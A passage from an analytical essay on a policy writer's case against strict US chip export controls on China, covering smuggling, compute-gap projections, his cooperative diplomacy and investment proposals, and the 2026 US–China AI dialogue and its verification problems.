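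The gap in chips is much wider. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, McGuire argued that the controls were working and dismissed a claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that China was "nanoseconds behind". Both men have a stake in the question, McGuire as a former official with a policy to defend and Huang as a seller of chips, so published product plans are better evidence than their opinions. A Council on Foreign Relations briefing compared Huawei's and Nvidia's plans up to 2028 and said that one of Huawei's upcoming chips would be worse than the chip it replaced. The speaker doubted that China could make anything dramatically better than the H200 for the next decade.

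Other parts of the Chinese industry have advanced faster. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* reports that the memory-chip maker ChangXin helped raise China's share of the world memory market from almost nothing to 5 percent in five years. But an industry expert quoted by Built In estimated that about 75 percent of the training chips in Chinese data centres still ran on Nvidia's software platform.

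Smuggling shows that companies are evading the controls, and also that Chinese buyers badly want the restricted chips, since they would be unlikely to pay smugglers if Huawei's chips were just as good. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says H20 export controls didn't stop China's AI progress* cited a figure of $1 billion in smuggled Nvidia chips over three months of 2025.

The largest known case concerns Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reported suspicions that Megaspeed sold Chinese companies remote access to American chips. The Information put Nvidia chip sales to China linked to the affair at more than $7 billion. An opinion article, *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), puts the value of all restricted chips that have reached China at $10 billion.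 Huang has told Congress that Nvidia broke no trade laws. These sums are hard to interpret because shipping restricted chips to China without a licence was illegal throughout, while renting them out abroad was generally legal until November 2026. That month, the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies.

### Whether strict controls would strengthen China's chip industry

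Policymakers in Washington disagree about whether strict controls give the United States a lasting lead or push China to build its own chip supply faster. Huang takes the second view, which is close to Werner's. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis, the AI company Anthropic and many China hawks take the first. They expect AI systems to start building their own successors soon, and think the United States has a short time to use its advantage in chips. They also make a safety argument that the United States can risk slowing its own development only if controls slow China's as well. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the controls because it competes with Chinese developers, and Nvidia has a commercial interest in opposing them.

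Rhodium projected how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies in 2030. The ratio depends on American policy and on how fast China's chip production grows.

| American policy | Slow growth in Chinese chip production | Fast growth in Chinese chip production |
|---|---|---|
| Looser: China rents computing power from American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
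| Strict: no smuggling or uncontrolled renting, and no H200 licences | 17 times | 5 times |

If Chinese production would grow at the same rate either way, strict controls give the United States a bigger lead in both columns. But if Werner and Huang are right that strict controls make Chinese production grow fast, the choice is between looser controls with slow growth and strict controls with fast growth. The lead in 2030 is fivefold in both cases, so strict controls would have provoked China for no lasting gain.

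It would still have gained something in the meantime. Rhodium projects a twelvefold lead in 2027 under strict enforcement, and people who expect AI to transform itself within a year or two care much more about 2027 than about 2030. The true figures could turn out very different from these projections.

It is hard to tell whether the controls drive Chinese production, because China's policy of self-reliance predates them. The Congressional Research Service notes that China already restricts foreign companies' access to its market as its own companies catch up. Werner concedes in the 2024 brief that China has long wanted its own capacity in key technologies, but says it used to pursue this through trade with the rest of the world.

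Since then Trump has offered China better chips, but Rhodium finds that Chinese leaders are still trying to do without them. They may always have intended to replace American suppliers, or they may no longer trust any offer to sell after losing access once. The second explanation supports Werner's account of how exclusion breeds mistrust, but it also implies that relaxing the controls now would do little to slow China's chip industry.

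## What he proposes instead

As an alternative to exclusion, Werner proposes giving China a stake in repairing the international system, so that both it and the United States have something to lose from a conflict. He explained how American diplomats could do this in the Quincy Institute's *Common Good Diplomacy*, and in May 2026 he added a more modest plan for Chinese investment in the United States. AI is only a small part of these proposals.

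### Common good diplomacy

Werner distinguishes the diplomacy that sets the rules of the international system from everyday business, military and political activity under those rules. He is happy for Americans to compete hard in everyday activity. When governments negotiate the rules, though, he wants American officials to treat China as a difficult but essential partner. He wants them to judge each Chinese proposal by whether it would relieve or increase zero-sum pressure.

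He offers four principles for these negotiations. The first is to include everyone, which in practice means at least the African Union and the G20, a group of the largest economies. The second is to praise and build on Chinese ideas that would help. The third is for American officials to criticise the results of Chinese policy without attacking Chinese leaders' motives, and to meet the standards they set for China. Werner points out that the United States gives Egypt, an autocracy, about twice as much military aid every year as China gave the whole world from 2013 to 2018. The fourth is to respond to bad behaviour with negotiations that offer both sides some gain.

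Werner's example of the right approach is the Biden administration's eventual response to China's offer to mediate in Ukraine. Officials first attacked Beijing's motives but later welcomed a Chinese role.

Werner suggests starting in four areas, of which climate change is the most urgent. He would expand joint research, which suffered when Trump closed a shared clean energy centre, and have the two countries jointly fund clean energy in poorer countries. In development more broadly, he wants Chinese lenders to co-finance projects with institutions such as the World Bank, whose stricter standards would then apply to Chinese money too.

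On trade, he thinks the United States could draw China towards common guidelines for subsidies now that Washington subsidises its own industries. He also wants to move talks on reforming international institutions from the G7, a club of rich countries, to the G20. He told Wilson that giving countries such as Brazil, India and Indonesia more say would also check any Chinese bid for dominance.

Werner does not include AI among the four areas, although ChatGPT had come out ten months earlier and he discussed Eric Schmidt's views on AI in the companion brief. AI would fit the framework in one respect, since an AI disaster, like a pandemic, could hurt both countries. But it is a harder place to begin than any of the areas Werner chose, because a better AI model may help an army far more than a better solar panel would.

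### His call for cooperation on AI

In March 2025, Werner briefly appealed for the United States and China to work together on AI. He was in Beijing for a meeting between a Chinese research academy and the Carter Center, an American foundation. Dang's short item in the state-run China Daily mentions a global framework to reduce threats to humanity and employment, but not what it would forbid, who would enforce it or whether it would cover military AI.

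His economic views help explain why he put employment next to threats to humanity. In a debate hosted by the Council on Foreign Relations (2024), he said Chinese leaders were betting on automating much of their country's production. He said workers could become a large, prosperous consumer market if they shared the gains. He feared that the gains would instead go to people who were already well off, while other countries raised barriers to Chinese exports, leaving China with more goods than it could sell. He was talking about automation in general, but the same reasoning applies to AI. If AI replaced workers in both countries without spreading the income, it would worsen the shortage of demand that he blames for the rivalry.

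At the Quincy Institute panel in May 2026, Werner made no AI proposal of his own. His colleague Denis Simon doubted that the US and China would develop AI together but thought they could jointly manage its uses and effects, starting with military ones. He had heard some people in China suggest that it might take a small accident to bring the governments together.

Simon also described a disagreement over where to negotiate. Chinese officials would like to work through the United Nations, which he considered a poor starting point for Washington. Werner also favours a wide forum in his first principle, but he told China Daily that the United States and China have a special responsibility as the leading countries. These ideas are compatible if the two governments agree on something first and then invite others to join. But other countries might resent rules they had no part in writing, which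 is Werner's own complaint about the G7.

### From economic reform to cooperation

Werner traces the rivalry to a world economy with too little room for both countries, so he expects cooperation on particular dangers to stay fragile until growth spreads more widely. He sets out his programme for spreading growth in the Quincy Institute brief for progressives.

He starts with wages. International rules protect investors' rights much better than workers' rights, and he wants global labour rights to be protected just as strongly. Higher pay in poorer countries would make it harder for employers to undercut American workers, and would also create more customers. On its own, higher pay could squeeze profits, so Werner combines it with a large increase in investment in poorer countries, which would raise their workers' productivity and let wages and profits grow together.

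Looser intellectual property rules would let more countries use existing technology to build their own industries. Werner would also let every country subsidise its companies, not just the countries strong enough to ignore trade rules. He would have governments provide healthcare, education, housing, clean energy and basic infrastructure around the world.

If all this worked, American and Chinese companies could both grow by selling to new customers instead of taking each other's. Leaders would then have less reason to see the other country's success as a threat, and officials could negotiate about shared dangers without assuming the other side was trying to trick them. Werner told Wilson that what American officials call Chinese overproduction could equally be called underconsumption, because billions of people are too poor to buy what factories can make.

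The proposal depends on many steps, and powerful groups in both countries would resist some of them. The Chinese Communist Party does not allow independent trade unions, so strong labour rights would threaten its control as well as raise Chinese exporters' costs. Werner wrote in 2023 that labour standards matched some of the Chinese leadership's goals, but he acknowledged that China had not proposed a global framework for them. American technology companies would fight looser intellectual property rules. Such rules would also do little to ease China's shortage of advanced chips, which comes mainly from export controls and the difficulty of making the chips.

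Timing is also a problem for AI, because building industries in poor countries takes decades, while AI developers release better models every few months. On military matters, Werner presents arms control talks and similar steps as ways to "buy time" for deeper reforms. An early agreement on AI would probably have to serve the same purpose, since it could not wait for the world economy to change.

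### Conditional Chinese investment

Werner's investment plan is much smaller, and one American administration could start it. *An Opening for a New US–China Economic Relationship*, published three days before Trump met Xi in Beijing, proposes that the United States welcome Chinese companies that build factories in advanced industries such as batteries, electric vehicles and robotics. In return, the companies would have to share technology, buy from local suppliers and meet standards for pay and benefits. Werner thinks China might even accept union neutrality agreements, in which an employer promises not to campaign against a union.

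The model he cites is the Industrial Accelerator Act, a law proposed by the European Commission. As he describes it, a Chinese direct investment of more than €100 million would have to meet four of six conditions:

- local ownership
- a joint venture
- technology transfer
- commitments to research and development
- local employment
- local production

A Chinese battery maker that wanted to build a €500 million plant in Spain could form a joint venture with a Spanish company, hire local workers, make its parts in Spain and open a research centre there. That would satisfy four conditions, so it could keep majority ownership and refuse to share its technology. Werner wants technology transfer to be guaranteed, so an American version would have to make sharing technology compulsory.

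Werner notes that China used the same techniques on foreign companies during its own rise. The United States did something similar with Japan in the 1980s, when it combined selective protection with pressure on Japanese carmakers to build in America. Japanese companies now account for nearly a third of American car manufacturing. Werner admits that their arrival lowered labour standards, so he wants stricter conditions this time.

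Oren Cass, founder of the conservative think tank American Compass, opposes allowing this investment. In Werner's summary, Cass argues that state-subsidized Chinese companies could outcompete private American ones in the US, take over the market, and then withdraw production, leaving American industry to collapse.

In the note, Werner dismisses this as "catastrophizing" that comes from a loss of confidence in America. He answered more fully at the Quincy panel, when the moderator raised an article by Cass. He agreed that nobody should trust Chinese companies to treat workers well or help local businesses, but said the same was true of American companies, which have also exploited foreign workers and left when wages rose. In his view, regulation matters more than a company's nationality.

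That reply addresses exploitation better than subsidies. A Chinese company could obey every labour rule and still use cheap state loans to undercut its American rivals. Werner's stronger answer is that competition should increase gradually, as in Japan and South Korea, where officials allow Chinese electric cars but domestic manufacturers still dominate the market. The conditions would also limit the damage if a Chinese partner left a joint venture after sharing its technology, because the American partner would still have trained workers and know-how.

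The plan also depends on how badly China wants access to the American market. Werner thinks the United States has considerable leverage now but will lose it as Chinese industry advances. On the day he published the note, his colleague Michael Swaine told the Quincy panel that Trump would have little leverage in Beijing, because his tariffs had run into trouble and the war with Iran had gone badly. Both men could be right, since a president can be weak at a summit while his country's market remains attractive. But Chinese leaders who felt strong would probably reject some of Werner's tougher terms.

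Trump has been more receptive than most politicians in Washington. In January 2026 he told an audience in Detroit that he would love foreign carmakers, including Chinese ones, to build plants and hire Americans. His officials have also suggested a Board of Investment to handle such deals. According to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026), the two leaders' September meeting advanced new mechanisms on trade and investment.

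The plan doesn't cover AI, but Werner argues that a better economic relationship would make security disputes easier to manage. He thinks advocates of conflict in both countries rely on economic resentment to win support for aggressive military moves. If so, a successful battery plant in Ohio could make an AI agreement a little easier to defend in Congress, though it wouldn't help enforce the agreement.

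### The AI talks of 2026

The two governments began talking about AI without adopting any of Werner's economic programme. Before the May summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said AI would be on the agenda. Simon hoped at most for the start of a process. The governments launched a formal AI dialogue on 24 September, when Trump hosted Xi at the White House. Axios reported that they would also set up a channel for AI incidents.

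Olsen (2026), in *Trump and Xi size each other up*, wrote that the September summit "produced no deals" and that delay suited the United States. ChinaFile credited the summit with the new dialogue but noted that it left technology competition unresolved. These judgements are compatible because a dialogue only commits each side to attend.

Some Americans wanted more from it. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, urged officials to agree on a way to define urgent safety concerns, share AI research and explore "pacing" the most advanced AI, which implies some shared limit on how fast it develops.

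The dialogue has a precedent from November 2024, when Biden and Xi jointly affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Biden's former national security adviser, Sullivan (2026), calls this the two presidents' first substantive joint statement on AI's dangers to national security. Sullivan once wanted as large a technological lead over China as possible, but now argues that neither country can safely race ahead without talking to the other about the risks. His change of emphasis suggests that even supporters of strict chip controls can see a case for negotiation.

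Institutional rivalry has continued alongside the talks. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, finds that both governments increasingly treat AI safety as a strategic issue but trust each other less. China has launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, and some people in Washington see it as a response to Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI supply chains. Under Werner's second principle, American officials would look for something useful in the Chinese organisation before deciding to oppose it.

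This record partly supports Werner. It confirms that Chinese officials are willing to discuss AI, which many of his critics doubted. But it shows that governments can start talking while the economic rivalry continues and the chip controls remain in place, so his reforms are not a precondition for talks. The reforms may still be necessary for anything more demanding, since the talks have so far produced no known limit on what either country may build.

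### Trust and verification

Inspectors can't verify a promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, but each government has its own reason to keep it, since no leader wants to lose control of the arsenal. But a country that secretly broke a limit on how powerful AI may become might gain a large advantage, so each side would want proof that the other was complying.

Compliance would be hard to verify. Inspectors could count chips and look for data centres that use a lot of electricity. But the same chips can switch from running a harmless service to training a dangerous model, and anyone who obtains a finished model can easily copy it. Because of smuggling, American officials probably don't know how many advanced chips China already has. Neither Werner's 2023 framework nor his reported remarks to China Daily deal with verification.

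More modest agreements require less verification. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) recommends considering subjects such as risk management, "red lines" for dangerous capabilities, and "if-then commitments", in which developers promise to take certain precautions if a model reaches a given level of ability. Discussing these is less likely to help China build better AI than sharing technical research. RAND warns that even a lead of a few months could matter if progress becomes much faster. Unless officials choose the topics carefully, this counts against the Center for American Progress's idea of sharing research.

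Other critics doubt China's good faith. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The world-shattering effects of the US-China AI race* accepts that dangers such as autonomous warfare call for more cooperation but denies that the West has a "responsible co-pilot" in China. In a debate with Werner at the Council on Foreign Relations, Liza Tobin, a former China director on the National Security Council, said Chinese officials had consistently shut down attempts to set up a round-the-clock hotline. She added that they had often cancelled military talks to punish the United States for something unrelated, such as a congressional visit to Taiwan.

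Werner doesn't dispute much of this. He told Wilson that China had been "very resistant" even to a crisis-management system because it feared the system would make the Americans more reckless. China's resistance is understandable, but that doesn't make a hotline any more likely to work. When Tobin's host asked Werner why he was optimistic about cooperation, he said he was optimistic only "in the abstract" and expected serious conflict given the leaders of the time.

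The AI incident channel may have better prospects than the military hotline. Naval accidents between the two countries are most likely near China's coast, where American ships and aircraft patrol, so Chinese officials can see a hotline as a way to make those patrols safer for the Americans. An AI accident could start in either country and spread to the other, which gives both governments a reason to want a warning.

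Even so, Chinese officials would have to keep responding on the AI channel when relations were bad. They broke off several sets of talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. If they cut off the AI channel too, it would be unavailable when both countries most needed it.
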